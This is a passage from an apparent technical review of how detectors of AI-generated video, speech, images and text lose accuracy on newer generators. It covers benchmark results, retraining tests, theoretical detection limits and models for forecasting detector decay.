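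People and detectors also struggled with different generators. The volunteers flagged only 25.2% of the clips that LTX 2.3 made from a real first frame, and they flagged real clips at about the same rate, so they could barely tell the two apart. Three detectors had AUROCs of 0.795 to 0.838 on those clips. With Grok Imagine, the volunteers caught 76.5%, while eight of the nine detectors had AUROCs below 0.5. An owner who relies on staff to notice detector failures would probably discover the one on Grok Imagine but might miss a similar one on LTX.

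### Fakes in circulation

All of these researchers made or chose their fakes for a test. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, instead collected material that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024, either on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free detection service used mainly by journalists at first. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages. Three published video detectors did far worse on it than on the data their developers had used for testing:

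| Video detector | AUROC, developers' test data | AUROC, Deepfake-Eval-2024 | AUROC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Styleflow | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The paper's abstract reports an average fall of 50% for video, but these scores give about 41%. Both percentages understate the decline because guessing alone would score 0.5. The three detectors lost almost nine-tenths of their advantage over guessing.

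Chandra and colleagues fine-tuned the detectors by training them further on 60% of the collection, then tested them on the rest. After this training, GenConViT came close to the best of six commercial video models, whose December 2024 version had an AUROC of 0.79. That commercial model caught 77% of the fakes, and its precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 21% of the real videos. The second- and third-best commercial models had AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.64. By late 2024, vendors who maintained their video detectors had still not produced one reliable enough to act on without a human check.

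New generators explain part of the gap between detectors' accuracy in the laboratory and on circulating videos. Without fine-tuning, GenConViT and FTCN were on average 21.3% less accurate on videos that looked as if a diffusion model had made them than on other videos. After fine-tuning, which included other diffusion videos, the difference shrank to 5.4%. But for videos with changes outside the face, such as an altered object or location, the difference grew from 17.4% to 35.5%. Most of these detectors are built on the assumption that a fake is in the face, and new training data did not remove that assumption. The collection is also harder to classify than ordinary traffic, because people often submitted items they could not judge themselves. The fall from 0.96 to 0.63 therefore reflects newer generators, different kinds of editing and a more difficult selection.

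A later test on political material gave similar results. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used 173 videos posted between 2018 and September 2025. The highest AUROC among 12 academic detectors was 0.737. Three commercial tools, tested in September 2025, had AUROCs of 0.780, 0.594 and 0.447. All three were less accurate than calling every video fake, which would have been right 81.5% of the time.

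Lin and colleagues also tested three detectors from a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.506 to 0.660. They suggest that these detectors may have become outdated because nobody maintained them after the programme ended. That is plausible, but the academic detectors were trained on a newer dataset with a wider range of generators, so the two groups probably differed before maintenance stopped.

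OpenAI's GPT-5, a general-purpose model, had the best video AUROC in the study, at 0.853. Its score may partly reflect knowledge of the events. Lin and colleagues note that paid models of this kind can look up current information online, and journalists or fact-checkers had already verified the videos in the collection. A new fake would have no such coverage on the day it appeared. The sample also had only about 32 real videos, so differences of a few hundredths between detectors mean little.

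The best commercial AUROCs were 0.79 in December 2024 and 0.78 in September 2025, but these figures do not show that any product kept its accuracy. The two collections differ, and Chandra and colleagues' contracts required them to keep the vendors' scores anonymous, so outsiders cannot compare the scores of Hive or AI or Not across the two studies, although both products took part in each.

### Synthetic speech

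Speech researchers usually report the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags. Random guessing gives an EER of 50%. Separation at that threshold is 1 − 2 × EER, so an EER of 10% means a separation of 0.80.

Like AUROC, the EER can look good while a detector with a fixed threshold misses more and more fakes, because the tester sets the EER threshold using the labels of the test items. An EER of 10% also doesn't show how many fakes the detector would catch at a 1% FPR.

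Two studies tested detectors trained on older synthetic speech on newer material. For *The DeepSpeak Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) cloned participants' voices with three commercial services, ElevenLabs, PlayAI and Speechify. They then ran detectors trained on ASVspoof, a widely used series of speech datasets and public challenges. Chandra and colleagues tested some of the same designs on the audio in Deepfake-Eval-2024. The table gives equal error rates (EERs). Those for ASVspoof and DeepSpeak are derived from the accuracies Barrington and colleagues reported, which are almost identical on real and fake speech for these three detectors.

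| Detector | ASVspoof | DeepSpeak: as published → retrained | Deepfake-Eval-2024: as published → fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 0.5% | 40% → 1.2% | 55.2% → 17.0% |
| RawNet2 | 1.0% | 46% → 6% | 48.2% → 20.9% |
| RawGAT-ST | 0.9% | 42% → 3% | – |
| P3 | – | – | 43.0% → 15.4% |

Detectors that were nearly perfect on ASVspoof were close to guessing on both newer collections. Retraining on DeepSpeak brought AASIST's EER down to 1.2%, so the commercial clones still differed from real speech in ways that AASIST could learn to detect. Fine-tuning on circulating audio helped less. Chandra and colleagues found that the fine-tuned detectors were 17.9% less accurate on clips with background music and 7.2% less accurate on non-English speech, difficulties that would remain even if no new speech generators were released.

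Changes in the real recordings can reduce a detector's accuracy as much as changes in the fakes. Barrington and colleagues tested a classifier built on TitaNet, a speaker-recognition network. The classifier had been trained on ElevenLabs clones and on real speech from TIMIT, a linguistics research collection. On DeepSpeak, it caught 97.4% of the cloned voices but also flagged 90% of the real ones. DeepSpeak's participants recorded themselves at home on their own equipment, and the classifier apparently treated the different recording conditions as a sign of AI.

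AASIST also did badly in the other direction, with an EER of about 27% on ASVspoof after training on DeepSpeak. The text detectors trained on GPT-5.6 likewise did badly on GPT-4.

Commercial speech detectors scored much higher on circulating audio. The best of eight had an AUROC of 0.93 and caught 84% of the fakes, and its precision implies an FPR of about 7%. However, the labels favour these products. When Chandra and colleagues could not trace a recording to its source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of AI and at least two commercial detectors flagged it. A fake that most commercial detectors missed could therefore drop out of the test or count as real. The true TPR may be lower than 84%, but the paper's figures do not show by how much.

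Error rates from the ASVspoof challenges do not form the single long series that a forecast needs, because the tasks changed between editions. The 2019 edition covered synthesised, converted and replayed speech. The 2021 edition added a separate deepfake task, and the next edition, ASVspoof 5, used crowdsourced recordings and included deliberate attacks on detectors. Each edition also drew new entries, so the winning error rates come from different detectors and cannot show how one detector's accuracy changed over time.

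Collections of circulating speech have a similar problem. Before Deepfake-Eval-2024, Chandra and colleagues knew of only one, which Müller and colleagues published in 2022. It has 37.9 hours of audio in one language, while Deepfake-Eval-2024 has 56.5 hours in 42 languages. A detector's scores on the two would differ even if speech generators had not changed.

A rate calculated by combining AASIST's results from different datasets could be misleading. Its EER was 55.2% on fakes that circulated in 2024 but 40% on DeepSpeak, whose two parts date from 2024 and 2025. A reader who treated these figures as a time series would conclude that synthetic speech was becoming easier to detect. The results justify a warning that a detector trained on ASVspoof may be useless on current speech, but they don't show how quickly it became so. To measure that, a tester would have to run one frozen detector on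 the same sentences and speakers, cloned with successive dated versions of a speech generator, and keep the real recordings the same throughout.

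## Why a new model defeats an old detector, and what gives warning

An old detector can fail on a new generator for two reasons, and either can produce the same drop in TPR. The new output may still differ from human work, but in ways the detector never learned. In that case, retraining restores accuracy, and the forecaster has to estimate how often such changes will come and how long each repair will take. Alternatively, the difference may have shrunk so far that no detector can do well. Retraining then achieves little, and the forecaster has to estimate how long that kind of material will remain detectable.

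### The retraining test

A tester can find out which of the two has happened by training a detector on the new generator's output and checking whether it can then tell that output from human work. The table compares detectors before this step, when they had trained only on older material, and after it.

| Material | Before retraining | After retraining | Separation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts rewritten by GPT-5 | TPR 26.6%, FPR 1% | TPR 100.0%, FPR 1% | 0.99 |
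| Abstracts rewritten by Muse-Glimmer | TPR 3.8%, FPR 1% | TPR 97.4%, FPR 1% | 0.96 |
| DeepSpeak 2.0 videos | TPR 64.2%, FPR 4.2% | TPR 99.2%, FPR 0.3% | 0.99 |
| DeepSpeak cloned speech (AASIST) | EER 40% | EER 1.2% | 0.98 |
| AIGI-26 images (AIDE) | TPR 0.1%, FPR 0.7% | TPR 88.2%, FPR 13.9% | 0.74 |
| AIGI-26 images (MAFDNet) | – | TPR 87.3%, FPR 10.3% | 0.77 |

The features had changed for text, video and speech. Muse-Glimmer is the clearest case in Nakajima and Mizuno's study. Its writing had become less like Llama's but was not much harder to tell from a scientist's.

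The same pattern appears in much shorter texts. *Hitting a Moving Target* describes detectors that classify single sentences from abstracts. One trained on Llama 3.3 output caught only 55% of the sentences written by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. On text from the model they were trained on, detectors almost always had a true positive rate and balanced accuracy above 89%.

For video, Richings and colleagues also tested whether the older detector was a useful starting point for training a new one. They fine-tuned two networks on half of the DeepSpeak 2.0 training data, one starting from the older detector and the other from a network trained only to classify ordinary photographs. On avatars, which were absent from the older detector's training data, the first reached an F1 of 61.7% and the second 81.2%, so the earlier training hurt performance. The older detector was the better starting point when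 new data were scarce, with videos of only a few dozen people. The other network needed videos of about 100 people to overtake it. The two generations of fakes evidently shared some features, but the newer fakes also had many new ones.

Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, offer a reason why a detector's features go out of date so easily. They described each text with 30 measurable properties, such as its punctuation, the variety of its vocabulary and how often it repeats phrases. To see which properties mattered, they used SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. The classifiers reached F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.80 on two 2025 benchmarks, but the most influential properties differed markedly between the two. The properties that best separated human from AI text within a benchmark were also the most sensitive to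 changes in subject, formatting or length. This fits the idea that a detector learns whatever works on its training data. It is only indirect evidence about new generators, though, because the benchmarks also differ in genre, with much of the human text in one of them being fiction.

### Why the result for images is harder to read

Retraining also helped on AIGI-26, but much less, with the best detector reaching 88.5% accuracy and an average precision of 94.9%. This may mean that modern image generators have begun to erase their traces, but a low score after retraining is weaker evidence than a high one, because the tester may have used too little data or the wrong detector.

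Ding and colleagues used only 5% of their benchmark for training, or about 240 generated images from each generator. In text detection, a training set that is too small can lower detection rates substantially. With 3,164 training abstracts, a detector trained on Muse-Glimmer caught 97.4% of that model's rewrites, but with 396 it caught 84.6%. A tester with only the smaller set would have seen a large loss that more data mostly removes. Nobody has yet shown whether more data would do the same for AIGI-26, but training on half of the benchmark instead of 5% would be an easy way to find out.

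The choice of detector mattered even more. Ding and colleagues trained 17 designs on the same images, and accuracy ranged from 55.0% for LGrad to 88.5% for their own MAFDNet. Someone who had tried only LGrad would have wrongly concluded that the traces were almost gone.

Results for individual generators don't suggest a general disappearance either. MAFDNet's average precision was at least 95% on 17 of the 26 generators. It scored highest on GPT-Image-1.5, a closed OpenAI model, at 99.9%, but Ding and colleagues took those images from another benchmark, and the way the images were prepared may have raised the score. It scored lowest on ERNIE-Image (83.5%) and SANA-1.5 (83.9%), and another detector, LTD, did better on SANA-1.5.

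A high score can also mislead if the retrained detector has learned a difference that has nothing to do with AI. Ding and colleagues tested their retrained detectors on DailyBench, another 2026 collection. LTD's TPR fell only from 97.8% to 94.0%, but its FPR rose from 23.6% to 90.1%, so it must have relied partly on something specific to the real images in AIGI-26. MAFDNet did better, but its accuracy still fell to 69.8%.

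A retraining test therefore needs the same controls on subject matter and file processing as any other test of decay, and its training and test data must not share sources. The tester should repeat it with increasing amounts of training data, because a low score doesn't show that the features have gone if accuracy is still rising at the largest amount. If the score is high, the tester should check the detector on human-made material from another source.

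The detector should also specialise in the new generator. When Nakajima and Mizuno trained one detector on a mixture of output from all 23 model versions, it missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though the mixture included some. A tester who retrained only this general detector would have underestimated how detectable Muse-Glimmer was.

### The theoretical limit

Detection depends on how different the two sources are, which is usually measured by total variation distance (TV). For any set of possible outputs, such as all abstracts that contain a certain phrase, an AI-made item and a human-made item each have some chance of falling in that set. TV is the largest gap between those two chances across all possible sets. It ranges from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources that never produce the same output.

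The items that a detector flags are one such set, and the gap for that set is the detector's separation, so the separation cannot exceed TV. *Hitting a Moving Target* states the same rule in terms of balanced accuracy, which can be at most (1 + TV) / 2.

The retraining test therefore sets a minimum for TV. A separation of 0.96 on Muse-Glimmer's rewrites means that TV is at least about 0.96 for that task. The sentence detectors' 89% balanced accuracy means that TV is at least 0.78 even for single sentences. A poor detector sets only a low minimum, so the true TV may be much larger.

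Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived the matching limit on AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The formula follows from the rule about separation. At any false positive rate x, the true positive rate can be at most x + TV or 1, whichever is smaller. The area under this limit from x = 0 to x = 1 is the expression on the right.

With a TV of 0.1, the limit is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, barely better than guessing. With a TV of 0.5, it is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. At a fixed threshold the limits are harsher:

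| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI-made items is 0.5, even the best possible detector would miss about half of the AI-made items at a 1% false positive rate, though its AUROC might still be fairly high. Catching 90% of them at that rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

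A forecaster can also run the formula backwards to get a minimum TV from a measured AUROC:

TV ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUROC))

For example, De-Fake's AUROC of 0.865 on images from FLUX.2 Klein implies a total variation distance of at least 0.48, although FOX could barely distinguish those images from real ones.

### Are AI outputs converging on human ones?

The limit applies to the best possible detector and doesn't by itself imply that detection will get harder. To reach that conclusion, Sadasivan and colleagues also assume that TV shrinks as language models get better at imitating human text. They acknowledge that this is difficult to verify, because estimating TV from a finite sample of real text is extremely hard.

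They support it with two experiments. In the first, they invented a language of three-token sequences, simple enough to calculate TV exactly, and trained small networks of different sizes to imitate it. Larger networks had a smaller TV. In the second, they estimated the distance between WebText, a collection of web pages, and the output of GPT-2 models of several sizes. The distance was again smaller for larger models.

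Both experiments support the assumption for models that only learn to imitate a body of text. They are much weaker evidence about today's assistants, whose developers train them further to give answers that people prefer. This training can make a model's style less like ordinary human writing, so a more capable assistant won't necessarily sound more like a typical scientist.

Nakajima and Mizuno's results don't show the predicted convergence. Across 23 model versions spanning more than three years, a detector trained on the version under test caught at least 97.4% of the rewrites at a 1% FPR, so TV on this task stayed at 0.96 or higher. The newest version, Muse-Glimmer, had the lowest TPR, which could be an early sign of convergence. But in a smaller run with the same prompt and 500 abstracts, at least one other version was harder to detect, with a TPR of 74.3% compared with Muse-Glimmer's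 84.6%.

The prompt affected detection more than the date did. At the same smaller scale, asking for academic language lowered the median true positive rate across versions to 88.1%, and the clarity prompt lowered it further. If people increasingly use AI for light editing, detectors could have smaller differences to detect even if the models stay the same.

In *Beyond Artifacts*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) make an argument about images similar to Sadasivan and colleagues'. They use a neural network to convert each image into a list of numbers called features, then measure the distance between the average features of real images and those of a generator's images. They argue that this distance shrinks as generators advance from GANs to diffusion models to autoregressive models, which build an image piece by piece.

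However, the distance between the average features of real and generated images can shrink without TV shrinking. If a feature is always 0 in real images and equally likely to be −1 or 1 in generated ones, the averages are identical, but a detector could still separate the images perfectly. The distance between averages also depends on which network computes the features. Liu and colleagues' detector learns from real images and slightly altered copies of them, without using any generator's output. It beat existing methods by 18.4% on a test set that included recent images from Seedream 4.0 and NanoBanana, so these images still contained usable traces.

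TV can also change because human writing changes. *Hitting a Moving Target* simulates this with human abstracts from before ChatGPT. A detector trained on human text from 2010 correctly recognised 85.9% of human sentences from that year but only 73.4% of those from 2020. This drop came from ordinary changes in scientific writing. The paper also warns that people who read a lot of AI-written text may start to write like it, which would reduce TV.

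### More text from the same source

Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the limit is too pessimistic in practice because it treats each sample on its own. Suppose a detector can examine n samples from the same source. The distance between n human samples and n AI samples, taken together, approaches 1 exponentially as n grows. A detector can therefore easily tell two sources apart over a hundred sentences even if they are nearly indistinguishable in one.

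For independent samples, a standard inequality shows how many are enough:

TV for n samples ≥ 1 − (1 − TV²)^(n/2)

If the TV between groups of samples reaches 0.99, some detector can catch at least 99% of the AI-made groups at a 1% FPR. Groups of 33 samples guarantee this if the TV per sample is 0.5, but 917 are needed for the same guarantee if it is 0.1. Fewer may be enough in a particular case, but small differences can greatly increase the number of samples needed.

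The reply holds only if all the samples come from one source and the tester knows this, without knowing which source it is. A platform can sometimes pool hundreds of posts from one account, though the account's owner may write some of them without AI. A teacher usually has one essay per assignment and can't make it longer.

The samples must also be reasonably independent. Neighbouring sentences share a subject and a style, so a second sentence often adds less evidence than a separate text would. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the debate, points out that Chakraborty and colleagues' result also covers dependent samples. However, dependence generally raises the number of samples needed.

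Finally, detection requires a detector that can use the difference between human and AI text, which matters most when an old detector faces a new generator. Nakajima and Mizuno's GPT-4 detector flagged 0.2% of GPT-5.4's rewrites and about 1% of human abstracts, so counting its flags over more abstracts would only strengthen the wrong conclusion that a human wrote GPT-5.4's text. Extra samples can't make up for outdated training, although they can make up for a small total variation distance (TV).

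### Vocabulary distance

So far, most large failures on text have been of the repairable kind. The owner would still like to know which releases will cause them. The best-studied warning sign is vocabulary distance, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the word frequencies of two generators' texts. To calculate it, Nakajima and Mizuno combined all the rewrites by each version, put them in lower case, removed tokens made up only of digits and counted how often each remaining word appeared. For two sets of word frequencies P and Q, the distance is:

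JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

Here M is the average of P and Q, and D(P‖M) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the sum, over all words, of each word's frequency in P times the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in P to its frequency in M.

Take three invented generators that use only three words:

| Word | Generator A | Generator B | Generator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| show | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
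| reveal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| suggest | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

For A and C, the averages in M are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. The three terms for A are 0.50 × log₂(0.50/0.25) = 0.50, 0, and 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.50) = −0.25, which add up to 0.25. For C, "show" contributes 0 because C never uses it, "reveal" also contributes 0, and "suggest" contributes 0.75 × log₂(0.75/0.50) = 0.439. The distance is half the sum of 0.25 and 0.439, or 0.34. The same calculation for A and B gives 0.06. If B and C were both possible successors to A, a detector trained on A would probably be more accurate on B's output than on C's.

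The 23 versions form 253 pairs. For each pair, Nakajima and Mizuno trained on each version and tested on the other, then averaged the two TPRs because the distance is the same in both directions. The rank correlation between distance and average TPR was −0.85, where −1 would mean that a larger distance always went with a lower TPR.

The correlation was still −0.79 after Nakajima and Mizuno removed the part of each ranking that the time between releases could predict. They did this because versions released years apart would tend to differ both in vocabulary and in whatever else a detector uses. The correlation was stronger for pairs from the same vendor (−0.92) than for pairs from different vendors (−0.74). It also held for their simple word-frequency detector (−0.83), though such a detector almost inevitably depends on vocabulary. With the two alternative prompts, it weakened to −0.66 and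 −0.73.

Each version appears in 22 of the 253 pairs, so one unusual model like Muse-Glimmer affects 22 points at once. An ordinary significance test treats the pairs as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is. Nakajima and Mizuno instead used a Mantel permutation test. They left the distances as they were, shuffled the names of the 23 versions in the table of TPRs, and recalculated the correlation. Shuffling whole versions keeps each model's results together. None of 10,000 shuffles produced a correlation as strong as the real one (p < 0.001).

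This makes coincidence an unlikely explanation, but it does not show that the distance can forecast a collapse. Nakajima and Mizuno found and measured the relationship in the same releases, rather than setting a cutoff in advance and waiting for new models. A rank correlation also doesn't provide the cutoff an owner needs to decide when to act.

Most encouragingly, of the 20 versions with a predecessor from the same vendor, the two with the largest distances were the two that caused collapses. If distance were unrelated to collapse, the chance of this match would be 1 in 190. But that figure holds only if the researchers chose this comparison beforehand, and two collapses give little basis for estimating how often this warning sign would miss a collapse or raise a false alarm.

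A detector's owner could have done fairly well on the same releases without measuring anything, by expecting trouble whenever a vendor began a new whole-numbered generation or a new family. That rule would have flagged the two releases that caused collapses, GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, but also Llama 4 and Qwen3, which caused none. Vocabulary distance ranked the two real collapses first, so its only advantage over the rule was avoiding those two false alarms.

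Calculating the distance requires a sample of the new model's text, and an owner who has that sample can run the detector on it and measure the TPR directly, which is more informative than any proxy. The distance could still help someone who has many detectors to check or who pays for every query. It may be more useful for long-range forecasting, because the sizes of past vocabulary shifts suggest how large future ones might be.

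A comparison of two models' vocabularies should use the same source material and prompts for both, since a change of subject also changes the vocabulary. The samples should be large and of equal size. In small samples, many rare words appear by chance in only one of them, which inflates the measured distance between the models.

### Embedding distance and changes of architecture

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, so that similar texts get similar numbers. The distance between the embeddings of two generators' texts can reflect differences in phrasing or structure that word counts miss. *Hitting a Moving Target* reports that detectors carry over better between models whose outputs are more alike, for example within Google's Gemini family. Its evidence covers fewer models than the vocabulary study's and comes from tests on single sentences, with a threshold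 of 0.5 instead of one set for a fixed FPR.

The measure that Liu and colleagues use for images also compares features, but it compares generated material with real material. A forecaster needs both comparisons. A large distance between old and new AI outputs suggests that an existing detector will need retraining, but retraining may not help if the new outputs are close to human work.

A change of architecture has been a poor warning sign for text detectors, though Epstein and colleagues' work on image generators had made it seem promising. Llama 4 and Qwen3 were both false alarms. Detectors trained on Qwen3's predecessor caught 94.7% of Qwen3's rewrites despite the new architecture. Nakajima and Mizuno add that vendors often don't disclose the size or architecture of their main models, so an outsider may not know that anything has changed.

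### The number and variety of training generators

The other signs describe the new model, but an owner can also look at the detector's training data. In *Community Forensics*, Park and Owens (2024) tested whether training a detector on more generators makes it work better on unfamiliar ones. They collected 2.7 million images from 4,803 generators, most of them variants of latent diffusion models that hobbyists had shared online. They trained detectors on images from 3 to 3,333 of these variants. Each training set had 100,000 images, so detectors trained on more generators were not also trained on more images.

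Performance on unfamiliar generators rose steadily with the number of generators in the training set and began to level off beyond 1,000. It improved even on GANs, although every generator in these training sets used latent diffusion. In a separate comparison, training on 1,000 randomly chosen generators always worked better than training on the 10 most popular ones, regardless of the number of images. The advantage was larger in accuracy than in average precision, so training on varied generators may especially help keep a fixed threshold usable.

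The variety of generator designs mattered as well as the number of generators. A detector trained on images from 19 hand-picked generators with different architectures did about as well as one trained on images from the 4,763 latent diffusion models, with fewer than half as many images. Training on both sets together worked better than training on either alone.

A simple count of generators can therefore mislead. Park and Owens compared training collections on 21 generators that were absent from their own training data:

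| Training collection | Generators | Mean average precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenImage | 8 | 0.912 | 81.8% |
| RED140 | 140 | 0.764 | 56.2% |
| Community Forensics | 4,803 in total | 0.987 | 89.2% |

RED140 covers far more generators than GenImage but did much worse, perhaps because it has only a tenth as many generated images. The detectors also differed in design, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Park and Owens consider even the best result's error rates too high for many critical uses.

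Speech researchers have started to separate these influences. *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) varies the number of generators (from a pool of 16) separately from the number of datasets that supply the recordings (from a pool of eight). A new generator often comes with new recordings, and a tester who adds both at once can't tell which one helped the detector.

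For text, more generators have not been enough to prevent a collapse. Nakajima and Mizuno pooled versions from all three vendors in order of release and tested each pooled detector on Muse-Glimmer. With 12 to 22 earlier versions in the pool, the detector missed more than half of the rewrites. When they used every available rewrite instead of one per abstract, it still missed between 44% and 67%. This does not contradict Park and Owens, whose detectors kept improving up to about 1,000 generators. But the hobbyists' image generators had much more in common with one another than GPT-4 and GPT-5 do, and there may never be 1,000 language models as distinct as those two.

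### Which signs have faced later releases

Nakajima and Mizuno properly tested two of these signs by taking models in release order, and neither sign did well. Change of architecture gave false alarms for Qwen3 and Llama 4, and training on a wider range of models did not protect detectors against GPT-5 or Muse-Glimmer. Park and Owens got a favourable result for images, but they held generators out of training without regard to release date, so some of the test generators may be older than those in the training set. For vocabulary and embedding distance, researchers have fitted the relationship only after the results were known.

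A proper test of vocabulary distance would take little work. Before the next release, the tester would fix the prompts, the sample size and a cutoff, such as a value between the distance for GPT-5 and the largest distance at which no collapse occurred. On release day, they would calculate the distance and publish a prediction before running any detector on the new text. After a dozen or more releases from several vendors, including some that the original study left out, they would count the collapses predicted correctly and the false alarms. They would also check whether vocabulary distance predicted collapses better than watching for a new model name.

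## Turning the record into a forecast

No warning sign has yet predicted a detector's failure, so forecasters have to work mainly from how fast or how often detectors have failed before. They can assume that a detector loses a fixed share of its accuracy with each new generator, that it loses a fixed share each year, or that it works well until some release suddenly defeats it. Published figures are enough to fit all three models, but none of the models can predict precisely how long a detector will stay accurate. The sudden-collapse model fits the record for text best, and it produces probabilities that forecasters can check against later releases.

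### Decay per generator

Fontana, Diko and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Deepfake Detection*, propose a formula for a deepfake detector's AUROC on material newer than its training data:

AUROC = 0.5 + 0.094 × 0.54^k

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and the detector is forecast to score 0.094 above that on the next dataset to appear. With each further dataset, counted by k, this lead shrinks to 54% of its previous size. The forecast AUROC is therefore 0.594 at k = 0, 0.551 at k = 1, 0.527 at k = 2 and 0.515 at k = 3. Fontana and colleagues conclude that any detector that stops learning will soon do no better than guessing.

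The researchers based the formula on more than 600 simulations, each covering 80 months. In every simulated month, they trained a small neural network on 10, 20 or 50 batches of 16 samples, drawn mostly from the newest datasets available. The runs used four network designs, all light enough to run on a smartphone, and eight ways of updating a network, most of them meant to keep it from losing accuracy on older fakes. Whenever a new dataset appeared, they tested the network on the datasets that were still to come.

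The two constants come from different runs. The 0.094 is the largest lead that any run achieved on any next dataset, while the 0.54 is an average over the runs whose general AUROC reached 0.75. Because the formula combines the largest initial lead with an average decline, it may not describe any detector that Fontana and colleagues trained.

The 0.54 is also an average of ratios between numbers close to zero. If a detector scores 0.51 on the next dataset and 0.53 on the one after, its lead over 0.5 triples, so the ratio is 3. If it scores 0.49 and then 0.53, the ratio is −3. Scores this close to 0.5 are common in these results, where the average AUROC on future datasets ranged from about 0.47 to 0.57 across the published configurations. With six datasets, each run can supply at most four ratios, and a few extreme ones could change the average considerably.

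The next dataset also doesn't always come from a new generator. The first four datasets contain mostly manipulated faces, while the last two, COCOFake (2023) and CIFAKE (2024), contain whole images made with Stable Diffusion, and both include output from version 1.4. If detectors failed only because each generator leaves its own signature, as Fontana and colleagues argue, those trained on COCOFake should have done well on CIFAKE. But no run scored above 0.594 on the next dataset, so something other than a new generator must have caused at least that failure. The networks may have relied on features of the dataset, or learned too little from their 12,800 to 64,000 total samples.

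A larger problem is that the formula starts at an AUROC of 0.594, which is already too low for any practical use. It describes what happens to a detector after it has failed, so forecasters can't use it to estimate how long a good detector lasts.

Other detectors have lasted much longer than the formula allows. Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, started from three large pretrained image networks, adjusted only 0.03% of their parameters, and trained them on the 2019 collection FaceForensics++. They tested the resulting detectors, called GenD, on 14 other datasets of face manipulations. These are some of the results:

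| Dataset | Year | AUROC of the three GenD versions |
|---|---|---|
| DFDC | 2019 | 0.822–0.864 |
| FakeAVCeleb | 2021 | 0.960–0.984 |
| DFDM | 2022 | 0.983–0.998 |
| PolyGlotFake | 2024 | 0.896–0.924 |
| IDForge | 2024 | 0.978–0.982 |
| DeepSpeak 2.0 | 2025 | 0.777–0.794 |
| Celeb-DF++ | 2025 | 0.835–0.895 |

FakeAVCeleb is also one of Fontana and colleagues' six datasets. The detectors scored lowest on a dataset from 2025, but their scores don't fall steadily as the datasets get newer. They did better on IDForge than on DFDC, which is five years older.

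The pretrained networks are newer than 2019, so this was not a true forecast from that year. Yermakov and colleagues also used some fakes from DeepSpeak and Celeb-DF++ to help choose their settings. But they used none from PolyGlotFake or IDForge, and the scores on those two datasets were higher than on DeepSpeak and Celeb-DF++. So detectors evidently don't always perform near-randomly on later fakes.

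GenD did badly when the kind of fake changed. One of its three versions scored highest of the nine detectors in Shykula and colleagues' DF26 test of fully generated videos, but its AUROC was only about 0.70. Several years of good scores followed by one sharp drop don't fit well with a formula in which accuracy falls by the same share at every step.

### Decay per year

A forecaster who has only dated material, without knowing which generator made each item, can fit a half-life in years. This is the time in which separation falls by half. If separation falls from S₀ to S₁ over t years at a constant proportional rate, then:

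half-life = t × ln 2 / ln(S₀ / S₁)

The test on images from X posts has the figures needed for a forecast. It used equal numbers of AI-generated and real images, so separation is 2 × accuracy − 1. The midpoints of the first and last six-month periods are about 2.5 years apart.

| Detector | Accuracy, early 2023 → late 2025 | Separation | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 74.16% → 54.04% | 0.483 → 0.081 | about 1.0 year |
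| Gemma 3 | 75.44% → 65.38% | 0.509 → 0.308 | about 3.4 years |

These half-lives are our own two-point estimates, since Chrysidis and colleagues report accuracies but no decay rates. They matched real images to AI-generated ones by year, so a six-month period may not have exactly equal numbers of each. Using each detector's TPRs and average FPR instead gives similar half-lives of 1.1 years for RINE and 3.5 years for Gemma 3.

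Two points cannot show whether the decline is exponential, because any curve with two adjustable constants can be fitted to both. A straight line through them would put Gemma 3's separation at zero in the summer of 2029, while the exponential curve would put it at 0.14. Chrysidis and colleagues plotted all six half-year periods, so someone with the underlying numbers could check which curve fits better.

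Small errors also shift the estimated half-life by more years when the decline is slow. If Gemma 3's final separation were 0.03 higher, its half-life would be 4.2 years, and if it were 0.03 lower, 2.9 years. The same changes would give RINE a half-life of about 1.2 or 0.8 years.

Even a precise half-life would apply only to one trained version of a detector. After Giakoumoglou and colleagues retrained RINE on newer images, it had a mean AUROC of 0.860 on 21 generators released after June 2024, so it would be a mistake to plan around a one-year half-life for the retrained version.

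The estimates are also limited by the X data, which begin before RINE was available and may include degraded copies of old images. Both detectors wrongly flagged about 30% of real photographs, so an owner cannot use the half-lives to predict how a detector will perform over time at a 1% FPR. A yearly trend can even have the wrong sign, as Tolstykh and colleagues found with LLMTrace.

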